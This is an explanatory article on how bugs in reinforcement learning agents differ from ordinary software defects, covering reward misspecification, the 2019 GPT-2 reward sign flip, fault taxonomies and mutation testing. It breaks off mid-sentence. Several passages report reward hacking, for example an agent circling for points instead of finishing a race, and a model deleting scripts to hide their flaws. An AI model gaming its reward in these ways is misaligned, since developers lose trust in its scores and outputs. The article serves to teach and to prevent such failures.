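# Bugs in reinforcement learning agents and how they differ from ordinary software defects

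## What a bug is in a program and in a learned policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, tries actions in a game, a simulator or the physical world, receives a numerical score for the results, and changes its behaviour to raise the score. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati et al., 2021) lists games, robotics, healthcare, finance, autonomous driving and the navigation of high-altitude balloons among the uses of reinforcement learning.

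Programmers write the code that trains a reinforcement learning agent, but the agent learns its behaviour in training, which makes the word "bug" harder to apply than in other software. An agent can misbehave because of a mistake in the code, the reward, the simulator or the training run, and sometimes it misbehaves when none of these contains a mistake.

### Requirement, fault, failure and test

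In an ordinary program the parts are easy to tell apart. Suppose someone needs a function that returns the square of a number. That is the requirement, and this is the code:

```python
def square(x):
    return x * 2
```

Suppose a function `square` should return `x * x`, but the programmer mistakenly wrote code that doubles `x`. That mistake is a fault. When another part of the program calls `square` with 3 and gets 6 instead of 9, that is a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the wrong internal state that leads to the failure. A fault need not cause failures all the time. Doubling and squaring give the same answer for 0 and 2, so the fault stays dormant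 as long as the program calls `square` only with those values.

To find the bug, the programmer runs the function on a chosen input and decides whether the output is right. Whatever makes that decision is the test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) also use squaring as an example in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. Their oracle accepts an output *o* for an input *i* exactly when *o* = *i*². Most oracles are weaker, and some cover only part of the inputs. A crash is an "implicit" oracle, since nobody needs a specification to know that crashing is wrong, but `square` never crashes. When nothing better is available, a person judges the output. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. They note that an oracle cannot in general be both.

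Once the programmer has an oracle, the rest is quick. The test with input 3 fails, and the programmer reads the one line, replaces the 2 with `x`, and runs the test again. The repair is local, because no other code has to change. The programmer then keeps the test as a regression test, running it after every later edit to catch the bug if it returns or if a new change breaks what used to work.

Nobody can test `square` on every number. A programmer is confident that it works for 7,319 partly because it passed three tests and partly because they have read the code, and can see that `x * x` treats untested inputs the same way as tested ones.

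The requirement can also be wrong. Avižienis and colleagues say that a service fails either because it does not comply with the specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. People therefore knew that a program could meet its specification exactly and still do the wrong thing long before anyone trained a neural network to drive.

### How an agent learns

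At each step the agent is in some situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment is the program or part of the world that the agent acts on. It responds by moving to a new state and returning a number called the reward. Often the agent sees only part of the state, called an observation. In a video game, it might get the picture on the screen but not the contents of the console's memory.

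A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In current systems it is usually a neural network, a large formula whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. An episode is one run of a task from start to end, and a rollout is a recorded run of a policy in its environment.

Training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

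*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … = Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The algorithm treats the policy with the highest expected return as the best, regardless of what else the designers want.

The training loop starts from random weights. The current policy acts in the environment while the program records the states, actions and rewards. The program uses this record to compute a small change to the weights that should raise the return, applies it, and repeats the process with the new policy. This can go on for millions of steps. A random number generator supplies the initial weights, the exploratory actions and much else, and a number called the seed determines everything it generates. Running the same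 program with a different seed generally produces a different policy.

A reinforcement learning policy produces its own training data, unlike an ordinary program or a model trained on a fixed set of labelled examples. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) give a simple example in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If the network currently rates "move left" highest, most of the new data will come from the left-hand side of the screen, and if it switches to preferring "move right", most will come from the right. They warn that this feedback can leave the weights stuck in a poor solution or make them diverge.

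Their own algorithm, DQN (for deep Q-network), learns action values. The value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on. The network outputs a value for every action, and the policy takes the action with the highest value. To train the network, the program compares *Q*(*s*, *a*) with a target, which is the reward it received plus γ times the network's highest value in the next state, and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference. Because the target depends on the network's own output, it moves as the network learns. To explore, the agent sometimes acts at random, with a probability that Mnih and colleagues lowered from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. The program also stores past experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, which smooths out the swings from left to right.

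*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The policy collects a batch of experience, and the program estimates each action's advantage *A*, roughly how much better the outcome was than expected from that state. It then makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, in small steps. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one, PPO maximises the average of min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*), where "clip" limits ρ to the range between the two bounds and ε might be 0.2. If an action had probability 0.5 and turned out well, raising its probability above 0.6 therefore doesn't increase the objective any further. On seven simulated robot tasks with three seeds each, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured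 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other penalty on large changes. On one task, training without such a limit left the agent far worse than its random starting point.

### Correct code that learns to circle

Take a racing agent with two options. It can drive to the finish line, which it reaches at step 20 for 10 points, and the episode ends. Or it can circle a marker beside the track, which brings 1 point every 5 steps for as long as it keeps going. The designers want it to finish and think of the small points as encouragement on the way. With γ = 0.99 the two returns are:

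- finishing: 10 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 8.2
- circling for ever: 0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁵ + … = 0.99⁵ / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 19.4

If circling earns an agent more than twice as much reward as finishing a race, a correct implementation of DQN or PPO that explores enough to find both options will learn to circle. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a real case from the game CoastRunners. A boat went round a lagoon hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

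The steps that worked for `square` work poorly here. The training code meets its requirement, which is to find a policy with a high return. The obvious oracle is the return itself, but the circling agent gets a higher return than one that finishes the race. The learning algorithm has no line to correct. A fault in the program might even hide the problem. If the fault made the agent explore so little that it never came across the marker, the agent could keep finishing races, and nobody would report a problem.

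It is not even obvious where the fault is. Three different edits would make finishing the better option:

- A prize of 24 points in place of 10 gives finishing a return of about 19.6, just above circling.
- A time limit of 50 steps leaves the circling agent with 10 points worth about 7.7. (Circling overtakes finishing only at step 55.)
- A discount factor of 0.95 gives 3.6 for finishing and 3.4 for circling.

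The first edit changes the reward function, the second the environment, and the third a setting of the training code. The word "adjudged" in the definition of a fault matters here, because someone has to judge which of the three is at fault. The reward function is the most sensible choice, because the points were supposed to stand for winning the race and do not. The discount looks unreliable as a fix, because finishing is only narrowly ahead at 0.95, and circling is ahead again at 0.9, by 1.4 to 1.2.

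The edits can also undo one another. Mnih and colleagues clipped every positive reward to 1 when training DQN, so that they could use the same settings for games with very different scores. They acknowledged that the agent could then no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. With this clipping, the prize of 24 counts as 1, finishing is worth about 0.8, and the agent circles again. Both the new prize and the clipping would pass any test of whether the code does what its author intended.

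### Where a fault can sit

A bug in a reinforcement learning agent can be in the training code, the numerical set-up, the environment, the reward function or the learned policy itself. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark in which a language model has to repair deliberately broken agents. The planned malfunctions span several of these categories and include clipped rewards, a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, and a data-centre cooling controller that trains on summer weather and then has to work in winter. The paper marks the cooling controller example "No code bug."

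Faults in the training code are the most like ordinary software defects. The requirement is clear, because a published algorithm comes with formulas to check the code against. But there is no oracle, because nobody knows in advance what return a correct program would reach on a new task. A low score may mean a bug, a hard task or an unlucky seed. Nikanjam and colleagues describe a developer who asked on Stack Overflow why a DQN agent had got stuck at a mediocre score on CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task. The agent never explored, because the code always took the action with the highest value. A fault like this, which raises no error and shows only as worse or odd behaviour, is called a silent fault.

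Learning can also hide a fault. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) corrupted the data passing between the environment and the training code in PPO runs on four simulated control tasks. For example, they replaced observations, actions or rewards with zeros or stale values, or falsely marked an episode as finished. When they corrupted up to 10% of the values, a check that the return had risen enough during training caught at most one run in ten, partly because changing the seed moved the final return about as much as changing a single value did, or more. The log could also be misleading. When every reward was set to zero on the Pendulum task, it showed a return of 0, the best possible on that task, while the policies really scored between −1196 and −1639.

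Most of the faults that the curves did not reveal did little visible harm to the policies. Of 728 such runs, 723 ended no more than three standard deviations below fault-free ones, though Gou and Lu caution that this may not hold for harder tasks or real robots. They did detect faults with a very ordinary test. Comparing records of every step from both sides of the boundary exposed the fault in all 585 corrupted runs where they kept such records. So an oracle exists for parts of the training process, even where there is none for its result.

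Correcting a bug in the training code is still a local edit, as in ordinary software, but it doesn't change the policy that the faulty code already produced. Developers have to retrain the policy, and a regression test of the result requires several training runs with different seeds.

The numerical set-up is the number formats, libraries and hardware that carry out the arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and not all in the same way. Gou and Lu found that two builds of the physics simulator MuJoCo differed in the last bit at the first step, so a seed no longer reproduced the same run on a second machine. In `square` such a difference would stay in the last digit. In a training loop it can change which action the agent chooses, which changes the next state and so the data for the next update. Gou and Lu cite earlier work in which changing one bit altered a run as much as changing the seed.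 No line of code is wrong here. The requirement has to specify how much numerical difference is acceptable, which is hard to know beforehand, and a regression test that demands identical results is useful only on a single machine.

An environment is usually a program with its own requirement and tests, and it can pass every test and still differ from the place where the agent will work. Training fits the policy to whatever the simulator does. If the simulated tyres in the racing example never slipped, the agent would learn to take corners at speeds that throw a real car off the road, while earning a high return in the simulator. More tests in the same simulator would not help, because the oracle has to come from measurements of the real track. Avižienis and colleagues use "coverage" to mean how well the situations in which people examine a system represent those it will meet in use. The cooling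 controller has poor coverage, so a perfect score in July is weak evidence of how it will perform in January. The repair is to improve the simulator or widen the range of conditions, and then train the agent further.

A bug in the reward function is a bug in the specification, because the reward defines what the agent is trained to do. Developers usually judge an agent by its return, so the reward is also the test oracle. A reward function that scores some unwanted behaviour above the wanted one (reward misspecification) therefore corrupts both, and longer training or a better algorithm only makes the agent better at the wrong thing. Finding the fault takes a separate oracle, such as a count of finished races or a person watching the rollouts. The fix may change only one number, but the whole policy depends on that number, and the new reward function may have an unnoticed loophole of its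 own.

Suppose the code, arithmetic, environment and reward function are all correct, and the learned policy still drives the agent into a wall at one particular bend. The fault, if that is the word, is somewhere in the weights, and there is no faulty line like `x * 2` to point at. Many different sequences of actions can win a race, so the requirement rarely determines the right action in a single state, and the oracle often has to judge whole rollouts. More training on the difficult bend may fix the problem, but the same weights also produce the behaviour at every other bend, and some of that behaviour will change. A regression test for a policy therefore has to cover many situations, including those that used to go well, and it gives a failure rate instead of the plain pass that `square` gave. Nobody can supplement the test by reading the weights, as a programmer reads `x * x`, and concluding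 that the untested bends will be fine.

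## A flipped reward sign in a language model, 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a training run at OpenAI that was meant to teach a language model to write cheerful text. Because of a sign error, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

The model was GPT-2, a neural network with 774 million weights that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. As a policy, it observes text and its action is the next token. In the cheerfulness task, it received 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more. Nobody has a formula for cheerfulness, so Ziegler and colleagues paid people to judge it. For each excerpt, these labelers saw four continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. From about 5,000 such choices, the team trained a second network, the reward model, to give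 higher scores to the kind of text people pick. They then used PPO to train GPT-2 to raise that score over the course of 2 million continuations. This method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The bug came from a refactor, a reorganisation of code meant to leave its behaviour unchanged. The bug made training favour the text that the reward model scored lowest. Labelers had been instructed to treat sexually explicit or offensive content as strongly negative and never to choose it, so the model soon produced only such content, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

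### The KL penalty

A reward model is only reliable on text similar to what the labelers judged. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 with an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward and nothing to keep the policy close to such text. The model learned to continue every excerpt with strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive.

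To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty from the score:

*R* = *r* − β log(π / ρ)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for a continuation, π is the probability the current policy gives it, ρ is the probability the original GPT-2 gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of log(π / ρ) over the policy's own output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so on average *R* = *r* − β KL. The KL measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is 0 if the two models are identical and grows as the policy writes things that the original would not.

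For the cheerfulness task, the target KL was 10, so a typical continuation was about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable under the trained policy as under the original. Spread over 24 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

The labelers judged only the mood of the text, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. They also intended the penalty to keep the policy in the range where the reward model's scores were reliable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still gives this second purpose as the reason for the penalty, and cites evidence that policies exploit errors in the reward model more as they drift from its training data.

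### Which sign flipped

The effect of a sign mistake depends on where it is. The table below uses invented values of *r* and KL, with β set to 0.1. Kind and nasty text are both ordinary English, so a policy can learn to write either without moving far from GPT-2, but it has to move a long way to write gibberish.

| Text | *r* | KL | Intended: *r* − β KL | Whole formula negated: −*r* + β KL | Only *r* negated: −*r* − β KL |
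| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kind | 2 | 10 | **1** | −1 | −3 |
| Nasty | −2 | 10 | −3 | 3 | **1** |
| Gibberish | −1 | 200 | −21 | **21** | −19 |

The intended formula scores kind text highest. Negating the whole formula turns the penalty for strange text into a bonus, so gibberish easily scores highest. Negating only the reward *r* leaves the penalty in place, so the best policy writes fluent, nasty text.

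The 2019 model wrote fluently, so only *r* can have ended up with the wrong sign. The paper's wording seems to contradict this. In its description, the bug flipped the sign of the reward and "also flipped the sign of the KL penalty", and flipping both terms of *r* − β KL gives the formula that favours gibberish.

"The reward" here probably means the total, *R*. Ziegler and colleagues say that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, which is true of *R* but not of *r*. Suppose the bug turned the minus in front of the penalty into a plus and also negated the total. The result is −(*r* + β KL) = −*r* − β KL, where the penalty is back to normal after changing sign twice, but *r* has changed sign only once. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script written mainly by Jai, gives the same explanation and suggests that deleting one minus sign, in code that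 the program used in two places, could have caused the bug. This explanation is a guess, since OpenAI has never published the details.

A minus sign is easy to lose here. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) goes through OpenAI's released code step by step, and its worked example adds β times the KL to the score where it should subtract it. Anyone who copied the example literally would reward the policy for drifting. (Hugging Face's own code reproduced OpenAI's learning curves almost exactly, so the slip is probably only in the explanation.)

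Most sign mistakes are less dramatic than the one in 2019. In an online discussion of the incident, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one participant reports having trained systems on a negated objective many times and says they failed to learn. Another objects that GPT-2's output was nowhere near "maximally bad", the paper's description of it. This objection seems fair, because the output was about the worst that the labelers' instructions described, within the range of text that the penalty allowed.

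### Why the run could look healthy

The flipped sign didn't cause a crash, because −2 is as valid a number as 2 and PPO tries to increase whatever reward it receives. Negative rewards would not have looked suspicious either, because a correct run also starts with many of them. Ziegler and colleagues had shifted the reward model's scores so that GPT-2's original output averaged 0.

The paper shows no curves from the faulty run, but its formulas suggest what they would have looked like. If the program plotted the total it was training on, the curve would have climbed as it does in a good run. In the table, nasty text reaches 1 under the faulty formula, the same as kind text under the correct one. A separate plot of the reward model's raw score would have fallen steadily, making the problem clear to anyone who looked at it.

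The KL would have looked normal too. During the cheerfulness runs, the program automatically raised β by up to 2% per update when the KL was above its target and lowered it by up to 2% when the KL was below. As long as the penalty has the right sign, this keeps the KL near 10. If the whole formula were negated, a higher β would reward the policy even more for drifting, and the KL would keep growing. According to *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book, practitioners watch the KL curve because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. This check works well for the bug that produces gibberish, but it would have missed OpenAI's bug.

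### Who could have noticed

The labelers may well have been reading the faulty run's output while the researchers slept. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues collected labels throughout training, on text from the current policy, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) says that these labels typically came back within about 30 minutes. Neither account says whether the faulty run was one of these, but the proposed remedy only makes sense if labelers were seeing the text. Ziegler and colleagues suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the assembly line, and this would have let any labeler stop the training.

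The labeling system gave labelers no way to raise the alarm. It showed them an excerpt with four continuations and accepted only a number from 0 to 3, so a labeler who found all four obscene still had to pick the best one. Honest answers could have made things worse, because the program periodically retrained the reward model on the new labels. With the sign flipped, a reward model that recognised obscene text more reliably would have been better at steering the language model toward it.

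Labelers in those runs also saw mixed sets, with two continuations from the current policy and two from the original GPT-2, and their choices showed how often they preferred the current policy. That share should have dropped to almost zero in a run that had learned to write what labelers were told never to choose. A program could have monitored the share overnight and stopped the run once it fell well below half.

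### Checks that would have caught it

The most direct check is a unit test, which runs one small piece of a program on its own with inputs whose correct output is known. Reward code is easy to test this way because the calculation is short. PyTorch's *get_rewards_ppo*, for example, is a single function that takes the reward model's scores, the log-probabilities under the two models and the strength of the penalty, and returns the rewards. A programmer can score a kind, a nasty and a gibberish output by hand, as in the table, and check that the kind one gets the highest reward. Both faulty formulas fail this test, which needs no language model and runs in a fraction of a second.

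A sign error can also occur after the reward is computed. Optimisers usually minimise, so training code has to negate the objective somewhere, and a test of the reward function would not catch a mistake there. A second test can cover the remaining code by marking one continuation as better than expected, running a single update, and checking that the continuation's probability went up.

An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false. The right condition is hard to choose here. An assertion that the reward is positive would fail constantly in a correct run. Even the penalty can have either sign on a single token. In Hugging Face's example, log(π / ρ) is −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64 for three tokens. An assertion that the penalty lowers the reward on average might well have passed in 2019, since the penalty ended up with the right sign. The condition to check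 is that *R* goes up when *r* goes up and everything else stays the same.

Assertions can catch other silent faults too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of problems in this kind of training, warns that a missing reward can silently count as 0 and recommends asserting that every reward is a number. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a test suite that caught three exploits in a draft reward before training, including fluent reasoning that contained no computation. The suite could not catch a bug that kept the instructions from reaching the reward function, so one part of the reward was always zero. A pilot run exposed the bug, and the training program now will not start if the instructions are missing from the data.

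Such tests are worth running before training. OpenAI could restore the minus sign quickly, but it had to retrain GPT-2 to get a model that wrote cheerful text.

The simplest check is to read samples during training. The 2019 model changed quickly, so a handful of continuations partway through would have revealed the problem, even to a reader who did not suspect a sign error or know what a KL penalty is. Reading also catches faults that nobody thought to write a test for. *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026) reports on a small language model learning to find and repair security problems in scripts. An early version of its reward counted the real problems the model found and ignored false alarms. The reward kept rising while the share of correct reports fell. People who read outputs from intermediate checkpoints found the model listing common warning terms without locating the faulty line, and deleting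 most or all of a script to hide its problems.

One participant in the online discussion called the 2019 mistake an ordinary bug that an extra hour of code review could have prevented. That is plausible, although two sign changes that partly cancel are easy to misread, and a three-line test is more dependable than a reviewer. Conventional practice works here because everyone agrees that kind text should score higher than nasty text.

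Letting labelers stop training helps much less when the code computes exactly the reward its designers intended but that reward is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues also ran into this problem when they trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the article 98% of the time. The reward had the correct sign, and no labeler would have stopped the training, since the labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones in 84% of comparisons, probably because copied sentences are quick to check.

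## Faults that developers report, and planting them to check tests

CartPole is a simulated cart with a pole standing on it, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The CartPole agent that never explored, which Nikanjam and colleagues took from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, chose its push with code that boils down to this:

```python
def act(self, state):
    values = self.network(state)
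    return argmax(values)
```

Every line here is correct, and the function returns the push that the network values most. The fault is two lines that the developer left out and the accepted answer put in:

```python
def act(self, state, episode):
    if random() < 2 ** (-episode / 30):
        return random_action()
    values = self.network(state)
    return argmax(values)
```

The repaired agent acts at random on every step in episode 0, on half the steps in episode 30, and on about one step in a thousand by episode 300. Without those lines, the agent tries only the push its network currently rates higher, so it may have almost no experience on which to base its estimate for the other push. The program raises no error, but the agent's score stops improving.

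### Eleven kinds of mistake

Nikanjam and colleagues looked for faults specific to reinforcement learning programs in 329 Stack Overflow questions with an accepted answer and 432 closed issues from the repositories of four frameworks. They discarded everything that was not a bug fix, along with ordinary programming errors, bugs in the frameworks themselves, and cases whose cause they could not establish. They found 47 relevant issues and ended up with 27 labelled faults of 11 types. They then asked 210 developers and researchers by email whether they had encountered each type, and 19 answered.

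| Group | Fault | What goes wrong | Had met it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interacting with the environment | Missing step | The program does not move the environment on and collect the reward | 37% |
| | Missing terminal state | The program does not notice that an episode has ended | 58% |
| | Missing reset or close | The next episode starts from leftovers of the last | 63% |
| Exploring | Missing exploration | The agent never tries anything but its current favourite | 89% |
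| | Poor exploration rate | It explores too much or too little, or stops at the wrong time | 89% |
| Updating networks | Wrong update rule | The formula or learning rate is wrong | 89% |
| | Poor update frequency | The program updates a network too often or too rarely | 84% |
| | Wrong network update | It updates the wrong network, or none | 84% |
| | Wrong gradients | It miscalculates the direction in which to change the weights | 68% |
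| Output layer | Wrong output | The network's output does not fit the task or algorithm | 47% |
| | Wrong activation | The last layer squeezes the output into the wrong range | 58% |

Most of these faults are easy to understand once someone points them out. For example, the target in DQN normally includes the value of the next state. When the pole has fallen, there is no next state, so the target should be the reward alone. A program that misses the terminal state adds a value for a state that does not exist, and the network then underestimates how much reward is lost when the pole falls.

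The update frequency matters because later versions of DQN calculate their targets with a second copy of the network, the target network. The program refreshes this copy only occasionally so that the targets don't move at every step. Refreshing it too often brings the instability back. Two of the developers in the sample, however, needed to refresh it more often.

A sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If an agent earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, the value of balancing the pole for a long time approaches 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, which a network ending in a sigmoid cannot output.

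Few of these mistakes stop the program. Of the 11 faulty programs that Nikanjam and colleagues examined more closely, two produced an error message, seven performed badly, and two showed unstable learning.

In the survey, 63% called missing exploration both major and hard to detect or fix, the highest share for any type. Since the fix is two lines long, the hard part must usually be finding the fault. The figure comes from 12 people, and they were not a random sample, since 191 others who received the email did not reply. Even if they had been, the true share could be anywhere between about 38% and 84%.

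The 27 faults are even weaker evidence of how common each type is, because they include only those that somebody noticed, asked about and had solved. Another 1,743 questions on the subject had no accepted answer. Nikanjam and colleagues read 207 of them and found that 32% had a reply that looked correct. They suspect that the people asking could not recognise the right answer.

### A checker that reads the code

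Nikanjam and colleagues also built DRLinter, a static checker, which looks for faults by reading a program without running it. DRLinter converts the source code into a graph, with nodes for operations such as initialising the environment, taking a step, exploring and updating the target network. It then applies rules that each describe one kind of fault as a pattern in the graph. The rule for a missing step, for example, applies if the program initialises an environment and no step follows. DRLinter lists the matches for the developer, who decides what to do about them. The check takes under two seconds.

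They tried it on 21 faulty programs. For 15 of these, one author wrote a working CartPole agent and another planted faults in it, and DRLinter found them all. The other six were real programs from Stack Overflow. On those six it had a recall of 75%, meaning that it found three quarters of the known faults, and a precision of 100%, meaning that all its warnings were right. (The paper's abstract gives these two figures for the real and synthetic programs together, but the results section ties them to the six real ones.)

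A recall of 75% on six programs might mean that DRLinter found 6 of 8 faults. With counts that small, the usual 95% interval for the true recall runs from about 35% to 97%. The six programs, which included the CartPole agent that never explored, came from the same collection that Nikanjam and colleagues had used to work out their fault types. Every program in the test contained a fault, so the perfect precision is weak evidence of how often DRLinter would raise a false alarm on correct code. DRLinter handles only DQN programs written with two particular libraries, and it missed a wrong activation function because its graph leaves out the inside of the neural network.

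The test suggests some faults that barely show in a learning curve, such as missing exploration, are easy to see in the code, and that a program can find them before training starts.

### When the reward counts as a bug

At the end of the survey, three of the 19 participants said that the list left out problems with defining the task, including its reward. Nikanjam and colleagues set these comments aside as not directly related to faults in the program. In *μPRL*, however, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) analysed 2,787 posts, found 48 types of fault, and made the reward function one of their main categories.

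Their reward faults include a reward that arrives too rarely to learn from and one that does not cover everything the agent might do. A subtler one concerns shaping, the extra rewards that designers add to guide an agent. A common method is to rate each state with a "potential" Φ and pay the agent γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at every step. Over an episode of *T* steps, the discounted payments cancel in pairs and leave

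γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If Φ is zero in the last state, the total shaping reward depends only on where the episode began, so shaping cannot change which policy is best. If the programmer forgets to set it to zero, the agent earns extra reward for ending the episode in a state where Φ is high, such as just short of the finish line after a crash.

The racing agent that circles a marker instead of finishing has a bug in its reward function under the 2024 definition, but no bug under the 2021 one. The difference partly reflects who was writing the code. Nikanjam and colleagues concentrated on mistakes in implementing the algorithm. Thomas and colleagues looked at people who take a finished algorithm from a library, so the reward and the environment are a large part of the code they write themselves. The 2024 list accordingly drops five of the 11 earlier types, for reasons such as the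 fault arising only when someone implements the algorithm from scratch. The broader definition seems more useful, because a developer whose agent does the wrong thing has the same problem wherever the mistake is in the code.

Drawing up such a list involves a lot of judgement. In the 2024 study, two of the authors labelled each post. Their average agreement before discussion was 0.546 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. It rose to 0.926 after the pairs met to resolve their differences, but that mainly shows that the discussions succeeded. The first figure is a better guide to whether another engineer would file the same bug under the same heading, and it is below the 0.667 that Krippendorff proposed as a minimum.

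Such disagreements can arise when a fault reasonably fits under two headings. Thomas and colleagues put a badly chosen discount factor, γ, under the reward function, while *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development* (Morovati, Tambon and colleagues, 2023) puts it under hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training. One of the paper's examples is a developer whose agent was not learning because γ was 1, which gave distant rewards the same weight as immediate ones.

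Morovati and colleagues studied the difficulties developers have in general, including faults. They went through 927 answered Stack Overflow questions and then surveyed 65 developers. The most frequent difficulties were understanding the concepts, using the functions of a library, and working out how to turn a problem into a reinforcement learning task. One developer wanted an agent to learn the game Flappy Bird from the screen but did not know how to turn an image into a reward. This kind of difficulty arises before there is any code to contain a fault, but a bad guess at this stage becomes a reward fault later.

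### Bugs inside the libraries

A developer can avoid many of the 11 mistakes by using a library, provided that the library is correct. Gou and Lu list faults from practice that raised no error, several of them in widely used libraries:

- RLlib gave an agent with no recent observation a reward of 0 in place of the one from the environment.
- Tianshou 0.4.2 dropped the rewards that an agent earned while its opponent was moving.
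- PettingZoo 1.22 converted some continuous actions to whole numbers, which would turn a push of 0.7 into no push at all.
- Gymnasium 1.3, in one of its modes, left the first reward of every episode after the first out of its statistics.

The Gymnasium bug affected only what the developer read about the agent, not what the agent learned. All four bugs are ordinary defects that a maintainer can correct in the next version, but people may already have published results from the old one.

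*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which such results misled other researchers, and traces it to two silent bugs in OpenRLHF, a framework for training language models. The bugs affected supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, often as preparation for reinforcement learning. One bug, in the optimiser, which updates the model's weights, shifted the average training loss when the optimiser ran on the CPU. The other, in how individual losses were combined, made the loss erratic. With both fixed, the loss curve matched the one from verl, another framework.

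The bugs had lowered the scores for supervised fine-tuning, which made two newer methods that mix imitation with reinforcement learning, LUFFY and ReLIFT, look good by comparison. On tasks similar to the training data, the corrected fine-tuning averaged 52.2, compared with 46.3 for LUFFY and 48.8 for ReLIFT. Adding ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards raised its average to 57.0. This kind of bug can be hard to notice because a baseline that is a few points too low still looks plausible, and researchers who hope to beat it have less reason to question it.

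Maintainers rarely see reports of failed training. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, searched 7,075 discussion threads opened since January 2025 in seven frameworks for training language models, including OpenRLHF and verl. Only 48 threads (0.7%) reported a training failure. Failures are probably more common than this suggests, because a user whose run goes badly can blame the data, the settings or bad luck before suspecting the framework. The code histories that Pan traced do contain repairs, including a fix to how NeMo-RL, NVIDIA's framework, calculated the gradient of the KL penalty. This is an example of the "wrong gradients" in the 2021 list, but it occurred inside a library.

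### Planting faults to test the tests

Engineers can use lists of real faults to check their tests. In mutation testing, they plant a known fault in a working program and see whether the tests detect it. Each altered copy of the program is called a mutant, and a test kills a mutant if it can distinguish the mutant from the original.

Changing `x * x` to `x * 2` in `square` produces a mutant that survives a test with the input 2, because both versions return 4, but is killed by a test with the input 3. Changing `x * x` to `(-x) * (-x)` produces an equivalent mutant, which no test can kill because it always returns the right answer. Tests that miss many planted faults will probably miss real ones too.

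Mutation testing is harder for a trained agent than for ordinary software, and it takes much more computation. The engineer plants the fault in the training program, so every mutant has to be trained separately. Policies trained by the same correct program also differ from seed to seed, so a mutant may do worse than an original because of its seed rather than the planted fault.

Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, examined how much the definition of killing matters. Their tool, RLMutation, plants 11 kinds of fault, such as noise in the rewards, a missing terminal state or a wrong loss function. They trained 20 healthy agents and 20 mutants for each combination of fault, task and algorithm, and compared three definitions:

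- The mutant's average reward is below 90% of its healthy partner's in at least 80% of the pairs.
- A statistical test finds a clear difference between the rewards of the healthy agents and those of the mutants.
- The mutants' rewards differ from those of the healthy agents by more than groups of healthy agents differ from one another.

The definitions often gave different results. When Tambon and colleagues added noise to every reward for agents learning CartPole with the A2C algorithm, only 25% of the pairs showed the required drop, so the mutant survived the first definition, but the second and third killed it. Only the third definition killed a mutant with a missing terminal state in CartPole with PPO. Noisy rewards for DQN on LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, survived all three, although 60% of the pairs showed the drop. Healthy DQN agents on that task averaged 155 points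 with a standard deviation of 84, so even a sizeable loss was hard to distinguish from the effect of an unlucky seed.

### Counting a kill, step by step

Thomas and colleagues count successes and failures in place of rewards. Their procedure is:

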